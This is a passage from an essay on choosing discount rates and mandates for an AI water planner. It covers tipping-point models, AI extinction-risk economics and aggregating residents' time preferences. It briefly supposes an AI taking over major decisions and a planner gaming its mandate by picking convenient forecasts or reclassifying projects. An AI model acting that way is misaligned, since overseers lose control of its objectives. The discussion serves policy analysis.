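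Critics of public decision can therefore point to the United States as evidence that the weight on the future changes with elections. Britain provides some evidence against this, since its 3.5% rate lasted from 2003 to 2026 under governments of different parties. The review that ended it began under Keir Starmer, and its main recommendation took effect under Andy Burnham, whose arrival in office is described in Actuarial Post's *Five pension questions the new Prime Minister must answer*. But both are Labour prime ministers, so the new rate has not yet faced a change of governing party.

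The American office also published a draft for public comment and sought expert peer review before it adopted the 2% rate. Neither step protected the revision, so the careful British process may not explain the difference. In both countries the rate is guidance from the executive, which a later government can withdraw without passing a law. Britain's may have lasted longer because few politicians fought over it, whereas American regulators apply theirs to climate and pollution rules, on which the parties disagree sharply.

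Another American rate has been more stable. A 1974 law ties the discount rate for federal water projects to the yield on long-term government bonds and limits its movement to a quarter of a percentage point a year. PolicyRisk's *Change in Discount Rate for Water Resources Planning* (2026) reports that the rate rose from 3% to 3.25% for the year to September 2026. The formula has lasted half a century because changing it takes an act of Congress. But the latest rise lowers the value of the reserve's protection from 68 to 61 million, and a project that only just passes a cost-benefit test could fail it for that reason alone, even though nobody has judged that later residents matter less.

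If a government can change the weight by order, elections can swing it. Putting the rate or its formula in law makes such swings harder, but also makes mistakes harder to correct. How far one generation should be able to bind the next is a separate question, though a planner that builds for 50 years at least needs information on how easily its instructions can change.

### Speaking for people who have no vote

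People not yet born have no vote on a law or in an election, and a council that raises bills to improve outcomes in year 50 loses support now. Public decisions might therefore underweight the future, just as surveys of living residents do.

Some legislatures have created an office to represent the interests of later generations. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires Welsh public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions and sets up a commissioner to guard those interests. The commissioner can advise public bodies, review how well they consider the long term, and make recommendations, but cannot veto a decision or set a discount rate. A body must take all reasonable steps to follow a recommendation unless it has a good reason not to or chooses a different course of action, and it must publish its response.

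The best-known sign of an effect is the 2019 decision not to build a motorway around Newport. A planning inspector had recommended the road, and the then commissioner, Sophie Howe, had argued against it. The First Minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected it because of its cost and the harm to the environment. Howe may have influenced the decision, but a government short of money might have rejected the road anyway.

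Offices with stronger powers have had trouble surviving. In 2001 Israel's parliament created a commission for future generations that could demand information and ask for time to comment on bills. When the first commissioner's term ended in 2006, parliament did not appoint a successor. Hungary had a separate commissioner for future generations until 2012, when it reduced the post to a deputy of its general ombudsman. Current politicians decide whether such offices continue, and they have less reason to keep one that often obstructs them.

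The Welsh duty to respond in public could work well with an AI planner. If a commissioner asks why the planner rejected the reserve, the city can rerun the program with a different rate or a longer horizon and publish what changes. This would make it harder for the city to neglect people not yet born unnoticed, though they would still have no vote.

### What one official number can hide

A single rate can also hide disagreement. Under the older guidance, British officials appraising very long-term projects calculated the result twice, once with pure time preference at 0.5% and once at zero. Freeman and Groom recommend dropping the second calculation and having the Green Book give one rate for any given level of risk and length of project. They also recommend that officials show the undiscounted costs and benefits in each period so that people can discuss fairness between generations separately.

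Using a single discount rate stops a department from choosing whichever result it likes. But if the city's officials saw only that the reserve's protection is worth 75 million, 25 million less than its cost, they would not know that most of the shortfall comes from the half a percentage point for pure time preference, which philosophers and economists dispute. Setting pure time preference to zero, with the rest of the standard schedule unchanged, raises the figure to 96 million. A table of undiscounted benefits would show the officials that the benefit comes late, but not how much of the result depends on the disputed parameter.

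The two aims are compatible if the planner decides at the official rate and also publishes what it would have decided at other rates. Repeating an appraisal by hand takes officials' time, which is one reason to keep the rules simple, but a program can usually repeat it with very little extra work.

Departments can also get round an official discount rate by changing their forecasts, even though the Treasury controls who may use the lower social insurance rate. Suppose a department cannot get its reserve classified as insurance and instead forecasts that the loss from a failure will grow by 1.5% a year. After 50 years the forecast loss is 2.1 times as large, and the protection is worth about 159 million at the standard rates, almost exactly what it would be worth at the lower rate. The department may make such a forecast honestly, since a growing city has more to lose. But Freeman and Groom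 find that some departments already assume growth in benefits that is inconsistent with the growth in the Treasury's discount rate. An AI planner that can choose its own forecasts could do the same without anyone intending it, so whoever controls the rate needs to control the main forecasts too.

Freeman and Groom would have every department use the same discount rate but let departments argue openly about the value of what a project produces. Health, for example, has had its own rate of 1.5%. They would abolish that rate, convert health benefits into money, and let the value placed on health rise as people become richer. A department that expects clean water to become more valuable could make a similar case, and the Treasury could ask for its evidence.

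### A number that ages

The old British discount rate included a growth forecast of 2% a year, the average from 1949 to 1999. The Treasury kept using that forecast long after growth had slowed. With η at 1, overestimating growth by half a percentage point raises the discount rate by the same amount. The reserve's protection is worth 68 million at a flat 3% and 54 million at 3.5%, so an outdated forecast could lower its calculated value by a fifth.

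The promised five-yearly review should limit this kind of error. Freeman and Groom also want the Treasury to act sooner if growth forecasts change substantially, or if the yield on inflation-linked government bonds stays below zero for a long time. In the 2010s those yields were negative for years while the headline rate remained at 3.5%.

An AI planner could update the rate daily from bond prices. This would keep the rate current, but the planner might cancel a reservoir because of a week of market panic, and the rate would change each time without a public decision. It seems better for the program to monitor the figures and notify the responsible body when one of the agreed triggers occurs. People can then decide whether the change is lasting enough to act on.

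### What a written mandate would contain

Existing AI rules contain little about who should choose a public planner's weights. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 treats a system as high-risk if it is a safety component in running a supply of water, gas or electricity. The developer must document what the system is designed to optimise for, and the people overseeing it must be able to override it. These requirements would make the objective easier to find, but they leave the developer or the buyer free to choose it. A program that only advises on whether to build a reserve might also fall outside the category, because it does not operate the supply. In the United States, a memorandum on federal use of AI from April 2025 similarly emphasises testing, impact assessment and human oversight for high-impact systems.

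A public body that wants an AI planner to use its weights therefore has to write them down itself. The table shows what a mandate for the city's water planner might contain.

| Subject | Possible instruction |
|---|---|
| Discount rates | 3% a year for years 1–30 and 2.5% for years 31–75, for costs and benefits in money |
| Horizon | Count every effect up to year 75 |
| Weights between people | A loss to someone with half the average income counts 2.4 times as much |
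| Classification | The finance ministry decides which projects are social insurance |
| Protected limit | No more than a 10% chance of supply failure by year 50 |
| Forecasts | Use the official growth forecast and the engineers' published range for the chance of failure |
| Review | Every five years, or sooner if an agreed trigger occurs |
| Override | The council may reject a plan by a public vote, with reasons; operators may act at once in an emergency |

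The figure of 2.4 follows from the η of 1.25 that Freeman and Groom recommend. They report that departments have applied such weights inconsistently. Each entry must be translated precisely into the program. A rate of 3% a year is a discount factor of 0.971 if the program plans in years and 0.9975 if it plans in months. If the reward is welfare instead of money, the program should discount only at the rate of pure time preference and omit the income weights, because the welfare function already contains them. The mandate must also specify whether year 31 is counted from the start of the project or from each new calculation.

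The entries can conflict, so the mandate has to rank them. At the standard rates, only the first stage of the reserve is worth its cost, but the limit of 10% also requires the second. The city therefore pays 5 million more than the second stage is worth by its own discount rates, and councillors who know this can decide whether they still want the limit. These figures use the engineers' best estimate of 30%. At their highest credible estimate, 60%, three stages are worth building at the standard rates, and the limit also requires three. The mandate must therefore specify which probability in the published range the planner should use to test the limit.

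A legislature can set a limit without agreeing on a price for what the limit protects. Freeman and Groom discuss a proposal for biodiversity in which the government takes its target from the Environment Act 2021 and analysts derive a price from the cost of meeting it. A city could do the same for safe water, with the council choosing the acceptable chance of failure and the planner reporting the cost of the last step towards meeting that limit.

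The right to override a plan should be separate from the right to change the weights. A council that rejects one reserve because the site is a much-loved park has not decided that later residents matter less, and the program should not infer this from the vote. But if the council rejects protective projects year after year, its official weights no longer match its decisions. Reviewers should then examine the full record of overrides and ask the council to defend the weights or change them. The planner should not be able to change the mandate, whether directly or by reclassifying a project or choosing a more convenient forecast.

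Councillors who all support "long-term security" may disagree over whether the limit should be 10% or 5%. They can settle on a number without agreeing on the reasons for it, as did the philosophers and economists who accepted a 2% rate. They can also decide which of several plans with stated costs they would approve, then check which weights would lead a planner to the same choices.

If the council misses a review date, the planner still needs instructions. Stopping all new work would be dangerous for a city whose aquifer is falling, but carrying on as normal would let an old mandate run indefinitely. A reasonable default is to keep the old weights for routine decisions and send every large or irreversible decision to the council until it renews the mandate.

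## Does the right discount rate make a plan safe?

The mandate for the city's water planner contains both a discount rate and a limit on the chance of failure. A low enough rate doesn't always lead to the more resilient plan. If it did, the limit would be unnecessary, and people who favour precaution could argue for a lower rate instead. Lowering the rate is enough in the case of the reserve, which the planner builds at 1.4% but not at 4.3%. But in some problems a planner that doesn't discount at all still takes the risk, and in others the discount rate makes no difference.

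### Three tests of a plan

Barfuss, Donges and colleagues (2018), in *When optimization for governing human-environment tipping elements is neither sustainable nor safe*, study the question with a very small Markov decision process. The environment is either prosperous or degraded, and each year the planner puts high or low pressure on it, for instance by pumping an aquifer hard or lightly. In the prosperous state, low pressure brings a modest reward and always keeps the environment prosperous. High pressure brings a larger reward but carries a fixed chance of collapse, and a year with a collapse brings no reward. The degraded state never brings a reward, and it has a fixed chance of recovering each year only if the pressure is low.

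The *cautious* policy always applies low pressure. The *risky* policy applies high pressure until the environment collapses, then low pressure until it recovers. Barfuss and colleagues score each policy by its discounted sum of rewards divided by the sum of the discount weights, which gives a weighted average reward per year. They then apply three tests:

- A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher value, whichever state the planner starts from.
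- A policy is *sustainable* if every state it leads to in the long run is acceptable, meaning that the value of being there is at least some chosen minimum.
- A policy is *safe* if every state it leads to in the long run lies in the *safe operating space*, a set of favourable states bounded by thresholds. In this model, only the prosperous state qualifies.

Let the larger reward be 1, the yearly chance of collapse p, the yearly chance of recovery q, and the discount factor γ. Starting from the prosperous state, the risky policy is worth

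(1 − p)(1 − (1 − q)γ) / (1 − (1 − p − q)γ)

and the cautious policy is worth its yearly reward.

Suppose the chance of collapse is 0.1, the chance of recovery 0.2, the cautious reward 0.5 and the acceptable minimum 0.3. At a discount factor of 0.5, the risky policy is worth 0.83, so it is optimal. But it is not safe, and it is also not sustainable, because its value after a collapse is only 0.14, which is below the minimum. At a discount factor of 0.95, the risky policy's value falls to 0.64, still above the 0.5 from caution. With no discounting, it averages 0.6, because the environment is prosperous two-thirds of the time and nine-tenths of those years bring the full reward. The planner therefore chooses the risky policy at every discount rate.

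If the chance of collapse is 0.3 instead, the risky policy is worth only 0.32 at a discount factor of 0.95, so the cautious policy is better. A planner with a discount factor below about 0.65 would still choose the risky policy. With these rewards and this chance of recovery, the discount rate affects the choice only when the chance of collapse is between about 0.14 and 0.5. The risky policy is better at every discount rate if collapse is less likely than that, and the cautious policy is if it is more likely.

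Lowering the discount rate can also make a plan count as sustainable without improving anyone's life. When the chance of collapse is 0.1, the degraded state is worth 0.14 at a discount factor of 0.5 and fails the sustainability test, but at 0.95 it is worth 0.51 and passes. In both cases, people get nothing until the environment recovers, which takes five years on average. The value is higher at 0.95 because a patient planner gives more weight to the good years after recovery.

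Barfuss and colleagues find that a policy can pass or fail the three tests in any combination. The table gives an example of each combination, with the chance of recovery fixed at 0.2 and the cautious reward at 0.5.

| Policy | Chance of collapse | Discount factor | Minimum | Optimal | Sustainable | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Yes | No | No |
| Risky | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.3 | Yes | Yes | No |
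| Risky | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.3 | No | Yes | No |
| Risky | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.3 | No | No | No |
| Cautious | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cautious | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cautious | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.7 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cautious | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.7 | No | No | Yes |

The last two rows show that a cautious policy can also leave people without a decent life. If a decent life requires 0.7 and low pressure yields only 0.5, the safe policy keeps everyone below the minimum forever.

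When Barfuss and colleagues vary all five quantities evenly between zero and one, the three tests give the same result for a policy in roughly 45% of the parameter space. Where the results differ, the most common case is a risky policy that is optimal but neither sustainable nor safe. These shares don't show how often the tests conflict in practice, because an even spread treats a 90% yearly chance of collapse as just as plausible as a 1% chance.

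### Climate, fisheries and farmland

Barfuss and colleagues also make rough estimates for three real systems, based on how long each typically stays in one state. They consider discount factors from 0.95 to 0.99 (rates of about 5.3% to 1%) and cautious rewards from 0.3 to 0.7. The last column of the table gives the results of their formula with a cautious reward of 0.5.

| System | Time to collapse | Time to recover | Caution is optimal at rates below |
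|---|---|---|---|
| Climate, faster collapse | 30 years | Practically never | 3.4% |
| Climate, slower collapse | 50 years | Practically never | 2.0% |
| Fisheries | 20 years | 50 years | 3.3% |
| Farmland | 100 years | 300 years | 0.7% |

For farmland, they conclude that the risky policy is very likely to be optimal but neither sustainable nor safe. For fisheries, the result depends too much on the other quantities to draw a conclusion. For the climate, it depends on how soon high emissions would cause a collapse. If that would happen within about 20 years, all three tests favour caution, but if it would take 50 years or more, a planner that only maximises discounted reward is likely to take the risk.

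These cases support the argument for a low rate more than the first example did. With no discounting, the risky policy's average reward is zero for the climate, 0.28 for fisheries and 0.25 for farmland, all below the smallest reward for caution that Barfuss and colleagues consider. A patient enough planner would therefore be cautious in all three. But if farmers who protect their soil earn only 30% as much as those who don't, caution is optimal only at extremely low rates, below about 0.1% a year.

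If the rewards measure welfare, the discount rate should include only pure time preference. At Freeman and Groom's 0.5%, caution is optimal in every row of the table. At Nordhaus's 3%, the planner takes the risk with farmland and the slower climate collapse.

### What the small model leaves out

The definition of safety allows no risk of collapse. A policy with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of collapse fails, just as one with a 90% chance does, because either will eventually lead to a collapse. Barfuss and colleagues call this an extreme position. If a city accepted a 10% chance of collapse within 50 years, any policy with a yearly risk below about 0.2% would pass. So some of the conflict between optimal and safe policies arises because the definition is so strict. But the risky policy in the first example would still fail this more tolerant test, because it has a 99% chance of causing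 a collapse within 50 years.

The planner in the model also knows every probability, and the chance of collapse never changes. A real aquifer becomes more fragile as its level falls, and its managers can see this and pump less. Barfuss and colleagues acknowledge that treating the whole climate as one system with a single threshold is a huge simplification. These simplifications make the numerical estimates unreliable, but one counterexample still refutes the claim that a low discount rate always leads to the safe choice.

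They suggest combining the tests by choosing the policy with the highest welfare among those that are both safe and sustainable, much as a planner with a cap on failure does. In the first example, this would lower welfare by 0.1 a year for a planner who doesn't discount the future.

### An island with one tree

In that model, caution reduces welfare by the same amount every year. *A Thought Experiment on Sustainable Management of the Earth System* (Heitzig, Barfuss and Donges, 2018) describes a case where one generation bears the whole loss. A small tribe on a remote island lives on the fruit of a single tree. A storm may some day destroy the tree, leaving the tribe with only grass to eat forever. The tribe could instead cut down the tree and build a boat to reach a rich, empty land. The voyage would take a lifetime, so one generation would suffer at sea for the sake of everyone after it.

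Give each generation a welfare of 1 if it lives well and 0 if it suffers. Let s be the chance that the tree survives a generation, and let γ now be the discount factor per generation. Then

value of staying forever = 1/(1 − sγ)

value of building the boat now = 1 + γ²/(1 − γ)

If the tree has a 95% chance of surviving each generation, a planner with a discount factor of 0.7 prefers to stay, by 2.99 to 2.63. With a factor of 0.9, it prefers the boat, by 9.10 to 6.90. The choice switches at a factor of about 0.795, which is a discount rate of roughly 0.8% a year if a generation lasts 30 years. The discount rate determines the choice here because the collapse is permanent and the sacrifice needed to avoid it comes early.

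But even with the same discount rate, other attitudes can change the choice. Aversion to risk favours the boat, while aversion to inequality between generations can favour staying. In one of Heitzig and colleagues' examples, the tree has a 98.5% chance of surviving each generation and the discount factor is 0.9. A planner that dislikes inequality then does best to leave after five generations. But the fifth generation faces the same choice as the first and has the same reason to wait another five. If every generation reasons this way, nobody ever builds the boat. In another example, a generation should stay if it expects the next one to leave, so each generation can use that expectation to justify staying.

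Rules without a discount rate don't settle the matter either. Maximin across generations ranks the two paths equally, because some generation gets zero on either one. A rule of staying within the safe operating space requires the boat if the island already counts as unsafe, and gives no guidance if it counts as safe. A theory of responsibility that Heitzig and colleagues outline favours the boat if the outcome to avoid is permanent collapse, but under it the tribe is also responsible for the suffering at sea. Heitzig and colleagues had expected most schools of thought to give a clear answer, but when one of them asked two practising Buddhists, both said the Buddhist position was obvious and then argued for opposite choices.

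A low discount rate therefore favours the boat, but it does not show that the boat is fair to the people who must sail in it. A planner that uses only the discount rate cannot take their objection into account.

### When the discount rate cancels out

In some gambles with humanity's whole future, the discount rate has no effect. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long society should run an advanced AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but might cause human extinction. To keep the model simple, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and the survivors then consume the same amount forever. If the yearly risk of extinction is m, growth is g and society runs the AI for T years, expected welfare is

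e^(−mT) × N × U(c₀e^(gT))/δ

where N is the number of people and δ is pure time preference. Changing δ multiplies the value of every option by the same amount, so the best T stays the same.

What matters is how much people value being alive compared with being richer. The planner should run the AI until a year of life is worth g/m times a year's consumption. Jones puts the figure for the United States today at about 6, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000. If the yearly risk is 2%, then g/m is 5, and society should never start. If the risk is 1%, then g/m is 10, and the answer depends on the elasticity of marginal utility, η. At an η of 1, the planner runs the AI for 40 years, makes people 55 times richer and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. At an η of 2, it stops after 4.5 years, with people 57% richer and a 4% chance of extinction.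 (Jones stresses that the risks of 1% and 2% are made up.)

The philosopher Toby Ord shows in *Robust longterm comparisons* that the result is much more general. Suppose a gamble multiplies welfare at every future date by k if humanity survives, and the chance of survival is s. If the whole future is now worth V, the gamble is worth s × k × V, so it is worth taking if s is greater than 1/k. The discount rate affects V, but V cancels out of the comparison. It makes no difference whether the rate is constant, how population changes or what other extinction risks lie ahead, as long as the gamble leaves these unchanged.

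This agreement about discounting does not make the answer safe. Even without impatience, a technology that made life ten times better would justify an extinction risk of up to 90%. Ord replies that there may be a way to get the same benefit with much less risk, such as developing the technology more slowly and carefully.

But the discount rate matters again once delay is possible. Suppose a technology would double welfare forever but carries a 5% risk of immediate extinction, and ten years of safety work would reduce the risk to 4%. If welfare is otherwise constant, waiting is better only when pure time preference is below about 0.22% a year. A planner using Stern's 0.1% would wait, and one using Freeman and Groom's 0.5% would not. In a model by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, described in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), gradual adoption may also be best when harms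 are uncertain and adopters don't bear all of them.

### How much extinction risk a planner would accept

In a second model by Jones, welfare without AI is no longer constant, because consumption grows by 2% a year. AI would make consumption unlimited at once, but with a one-time risk of extinction. At an η of 2, even unlimited consumption adds only a limited amount of welfare, and the planner accepts a risk of up to 7.1%. Placing more weight on the future lowers this to 3.1%, because extinction is permanent, while AI's advantage lasts only until ordinary growth brings people most of the same welfare.

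The effect reverses if AI also halves the death rate. The planner then accepts a risk of up to 30% at the original discount rate and 91% at the lower one. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths mean permanently faster population growth, and a planner that adds up everyone's welfare and hardly discounts it puts an enormous value on this growth. In a separate example without discounting, where the number of births each year is fixed, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%. A low discount rate can therefore make a planner accept less risk or more, depending on whether the gamble's benefit is temporary or permanent.

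Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask in *The Economics of p(doom)* how much danger a planner should accept from an AI that could do all human work and then take over the main decisions. The table shows their results for an economy that grows by 1.75% a year without such an AI and 30% with it.

| | Discount rate 1% | Discount rate 3% | Discount rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest acceptable date of certain extinction, η = 1.5 | 613 years | 196 years | 118 years |
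| Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction, η = 1 | 69% | 45% | 34% |
| Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction, η = 1.5 | 0.22% | 0.28% | 0.28% |
| Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction, η = 2 | 0.0007% | 0.0012% | 0.0013% |

If extinction comes later, the discount rate matters a great deal, because the planner is trading early wealth against the loss of everything after a certain date. If extinction would be immediate, η matters far more than the discount rate. At a discount rate of 3%, raising η from 1 to 1.5 cuts the acceptable risk from 45% to 0.28%. (Growiec and Prettner's text gives the second figure as 0.0028%, but their table has 0.0028, which is 0.28%.) They also write that a more patient population would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction, but in their results this holds only when η is 1 or less.

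These very small figures also depend on how good life is assumed to be today. The results in the table imply that current consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life is no better than death. When η is 1.5, people at that level of consumption already have over 99% of the welfare that any amount of consumption could give them, so further growth can add very little. If current consumption were only 50 times the level at which life is no better than death, the acceptable immediate risk at a 3% discount rate would be about 8.8% instead of 0.28%. Growiec and Prettner's case for caution is therefore much more sensitive to the value of present life than to the discount rate.

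The case for spending money on safety depends less on such choices. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person in the United States, more than a year's income. In most of the paper's scenarios, the benefit to people alive today is enough to justify spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing AI risk, even if future generations count for nothing.

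### What makes the rate decisive

The discount rate matters most when costs and benefits come at different times, as with the water reserve. In Ord's gamble, the possible gain and loss are both proportional to the value of the whole future, so changing the rate changes both by the same factor.

How long a collapse lasts is just as important. Suppose that pumping an aquifer hard doubles the city's yearly benefit but carries a 2% yearly chance of collapse. In Barfuss and colleagues' model, if the aquifer can never recover, the planner pumps cautiously at any discount rate below about 2.1%. If it recovers in ten years on average, hard pumping gives an average yearly benefit of 0.82, against 0.5 for cautious pumping, and the planner pumps hard at every discount rate. Even a planner that didn't discount at all would pump hard unless recovery took more than about 48 years. A designer who relies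 on a low discount rate for safety therefore also relies on an estimate of the recovery time, which is hard to make for an aquifer that has never collapsed.

Running the planner at several discount rates, including zero, shows whether its choice depends on the rate. If the planner takes the risk at every rate, arguing for a lower one won't help. Anyone who finds the risk unacceptable has to set a limit on it or show that the reward omits some of the harm, such as deaths in the years before the aquifer recovers.

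## Can people with different time preferences share one objective?

Residents of a city rarely agree on how much the future should count, so running a planner at several discount rates also shows which residents each plan would satisfy. Some care mostly about this year's water bill, while others care about the water network's condition in ten years almost as much as its condition today. The obvious way to serve both groups is to value each plan at each group's discount rate and add the results.

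A planner with this objective can put off good work forever. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives an example in which an agent keeps choosing play over work. The same numbers can be used for a city's water network. Each year the city either keeps bills low or raises them to pay for repairs. Residents who want low bills value a year of them at 0.5 and have a discount factor of 0.5. Residents who want a sound network value a year of repairs at 0.3 and have a discount factor of 0.9.

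| Plan | Value of low bills | Value of repairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low bills every year | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Repairs every year | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Low bills for one year, then repairs | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Low bills for two years, then repairs | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is a single year of low bills followed by repairs. This year, low bills are worth 0.5 and repairs 0.3. Seen from today, next year's low bills are worth 0.25 and next year's repairs 0.27. The planner therefore keeps bills low this year and schedules the repairs for next year. When next year comes, it repeats the calculation from the new date, gets the same answer and postpones the repairs again. The city never repairs anything and ends up with the plan worth 1.00, the lowest of the four.

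Either group alone would keep to its own plan, so the reversal comes entirely from adding the groups together. To an observer, it looks just like hyperbolic discounting in one person. If people's discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight they put on a reward t years away is 1/(1 + t), the hyperbolic formula with k = 1. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) warns that a researcher who averages behaviour across a population may find a bias towards the present that none of its members has. A program that learns one set of weights from a whole city's choices could make the same mistake.

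### Why fixed weights fail

Pitis proves that choosing the weights more carefully would not solve the problem. The theorem starts from conditions that each look reasonable:

- *Expected utility.* Each group, and the planner on behalf of all of them, ranks risky plans by the average value of their outcomes, weighted by probability.
- *Dynamic consistency.* If the planner prefers one plan for next year to another, it still prefers that plan when next year arrives.
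- *Pareto indifference.* If every group finds two plans equally good, so does the planner.
- *Technical conditions.* The method must work for any preferences the groups may have, and each group's preferences must be able to affect the result.

If discount factors can differ, no planner that ranks plans by the present state alone can meet all of these conditions.

In outline, the proof uses John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem that expected utility and Pareto indifference together require the planner to add up the groups' values with fixed weights. Dynamic consistency requires it to discount next year's combined value by a single factor. Suppose two plans are identical this year and equally good for the low-bills group, but differ by 1 next year for the network group. If the planner adds up the groups' values today, the plans differ by 0.9 times the network group's weight. If it discounts next year's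 combined value, they differ by the planner's factor times the same weight. The planner's factor must therefore be 0.9. But the same reasoning, applied to two plans that differ only for the low-bills group, requires a factor of 0.5.

If both groups had the same factor, the contradiction would disappear and an ordinary weighted sum would work.

### Weights that change with time

The planner can avoid this problem by letting the weights depend on what has already happened. Each year, it multiplies each group's weight by that group's own discount factor. In the example, both weights start at 1, and after a year they are 0.5 for the low-bills group and 0.9 for the network group. Another year of low bills is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and a year of repairs is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The repairs start on time and continue because the low-bills group's weight keeps shrinking faster.

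With these weights the reward is no longer Markovian, because the same repair to the same pipes earns a different score depending on what came before it. Storing the whole history would make the planning problem enormous, but Pitis shows that one extra number per objective is enough. If the discount factors are constant, these numbers depend only on how many years have passed, so the program only needs to count the years. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) similarly concludes that the state has to include elapsed time under non-exponential discounting in general, because a program that restarts its objective at every step may not be optimal for any fixed objective.

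Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, show what counting is worth. Alice and Bob run a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. Expanding it would cost each of them $1 million once and raise their earnings to $6 million a year. Alice, with a discount factor of 2/3, wants to expand at once, and Bob, with a factor of 1/3, never wants to. The highest combined value, 14.1 million, comes from waiting exactly two years. A planner that can't count must either expand at once, for 13.0 million, or never, for 13.5 million. It can do slightly better by expanding with a probability of one in four each year, which gives 13.7 million. (Bahmani and colleagues attach the one in four to waiting, but the total they report fits expanding.)

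A counter also makes the best plan easier to find. For a program without memory, finding it is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. With a counter, the time grows polynomially with the size of the problem, unless two people's discount factors are extremely close. Close factors can also prolong the compromise. In an example with factors of about 0.526 and 0.524, the less patient person's wishes prevail for the first 762 steps.

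Bahmani and colleagues prove that the more patient person always ends up deciding, but at realistic rates this takes decades. Suppose residents with Stern's pure time preference of 0.1% a year and residents with Nordhaus's 3% start with equal weight. The impatient residents' share of the weight falls to 19% after 50 years and 5% after 100.

### When shrinking weights are fair

Economists found a similar impossibility before Pitis. Jackson and Yariv prove that if people's discount factors differ at all, any method of combining their preferences that respects unanimity and does not let one person decide everything is inconsistent over time. *The aggregation of preferences* (2011), by Zuber, shows that a planner that respects unanimity and ignores the past can be consistent only under strict conditions, which people's preferences are unlikely to meet.

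Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that Jackson and Yariv's result depends on an unstated assumption that the planner ranks possible futures the same way at every date (*time invariance*). A planner that drops this assumption can be consistent if it uses the same shrinking weights that Pitis later derived for machines. Millner and Heal also question the experimental evidence. In Jackson and Yariv's laboratory, three-quarters of the people who chose for a group favoured the present, and fewer than 2% counted as consistent. But these people made only one-off choices, so none had an earlier plan to abandon.

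Millner and Heal defend shrinking weights with a story about twins. Ada and Bertha inherit a fortune on their 60th birthday, and a planner divides it equally. Ada is impatient and spends most of her half within ten years, while Bertha saves. A time-invariant planner who came back after ten years would treat the sisters' claims as unchanged, and would therefore give some of Bertha's savings to Ada. Most people would think this unfair to Bertha. A consistent planner would leave the money alone, because Ada has already enjoyed her share.

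### The first generation decides for the rest

The argument that the weights are fair between Ada and Bertha depends on both twins being present throughout. It fails between generations because a city's residents change. Someone born in year 40 who wants low bills in year 50 belongs to the group with 19% of the weight. That group's weight fell because its earlier members got what they wanted first, but this resident got none of the benefit.

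A fully consistent planner never reverses its plans, so whatever the residents' preferences are, the people who set the original weights decide for everyone later. If they care a great deal about the network, their descendants must keep paying for it even if they would rather spend the money on schools. If they care little, their descendants inherit bad pipes and a planner that still gives repairs a low weight.

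Including later generations in the original sum does not help much. Over an endless future, the weights can add up to a finite total only if nearly all of the weight falls on a limited number of early generations, which then decide in place of the first. Pitis also considers ignoring dates and choosing the policy with the best long-run average. In the example, that policy is to make repairs every year, which is worth 3.00. But one year of low bills at the start would have raised the first generation's value to 3.20 without making any later generation worse off.

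Millner and Heal think it "excessively demanding" to expect groups separated by decades or centuries to have the same collective preferences. A long-term planner has to let later people change the weights but also prevent endless postponement.

### Letting old preferences fade

The simplest compromise is to keep the plan for a fixed number of years and then restore the starting weights. In the example, a reset every 30 years allows one year of low bills in each 30 and is worth 3.19 to the first generation. A reset every five years is worth 2.78, which is less than repairing every year but far more than never repairing. The promised five-yearly review of the British discount rate would be a reset of this kind only if officials discarded the accumulated weights each time. They could instead keep the weights and change the plan only if people's preferences had changed.

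Pitis prefers a gradual version called *historical discounting*, which discounts the past as well as the future. Each year, the planner calculates

new weight = μ × (old weight × own discount factor ÷ shared discount factor) + (1 − μ) × present generation's weight

where μ is a number from 0 to 1. (Pitis writes it as η, which here already stands for the elasticity of marginal utility.) With μ at 1, the planner is fully consistent and the first generation decides. With μ at 0, each generation starts afresh. In between, the influence of old preferences fades. At 0.9 it halves in under seven years, and at 0.98 in about 34.

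To test this, Pitis lets preferences change. In the water version, residents at first want low bills every year. Over ten years, they gradually come to want only an occasional year of low bills, which is worth 0.5 if bills have not been low in the previous nine years and nothing otherwise. The network group's preferences stay the same.

| μ | Resulting plan | Value to the first generation |
|---|---|---|
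| 0 | Low bills for 5 years, then one year in ten | 2.635 |
| 0.30 | Low bills for 5 years, then one year in ten | 2.635 |
| 0.50 | Low bills for 3 years, then one year in ten | 2.932 |
| 0.90 | Low bills for 1 year, repairs for 14, then low bills one year in ten | 3.105 |
| 0.95 | Low bills for 1 year, repairs for 23, then low bills one year in ten | 3.163 |
| 0.98 | Low bills for 1 year, repairs for 50, then low bills one year in ten | 3.198 |
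| 1 | Low bills for 1 year, then repairs forever | 3.200 |

With μ at 0.9, the first generation keeps 97% of the value it would get from full control, and the planner adopts the new preference after 15 years. Raising μ to 0.98 gains the first generation another 3% but makes later residents wait 36 years longer. On these figures, a setting near 0.9 looks much fairer than one near 1, since the early generation gives up so little. But this is one small example with invented numbers, and it assumes that each year's choice has no effect on what the city can do later. In a real network, a mistaken postponement could damage pipes for decades.

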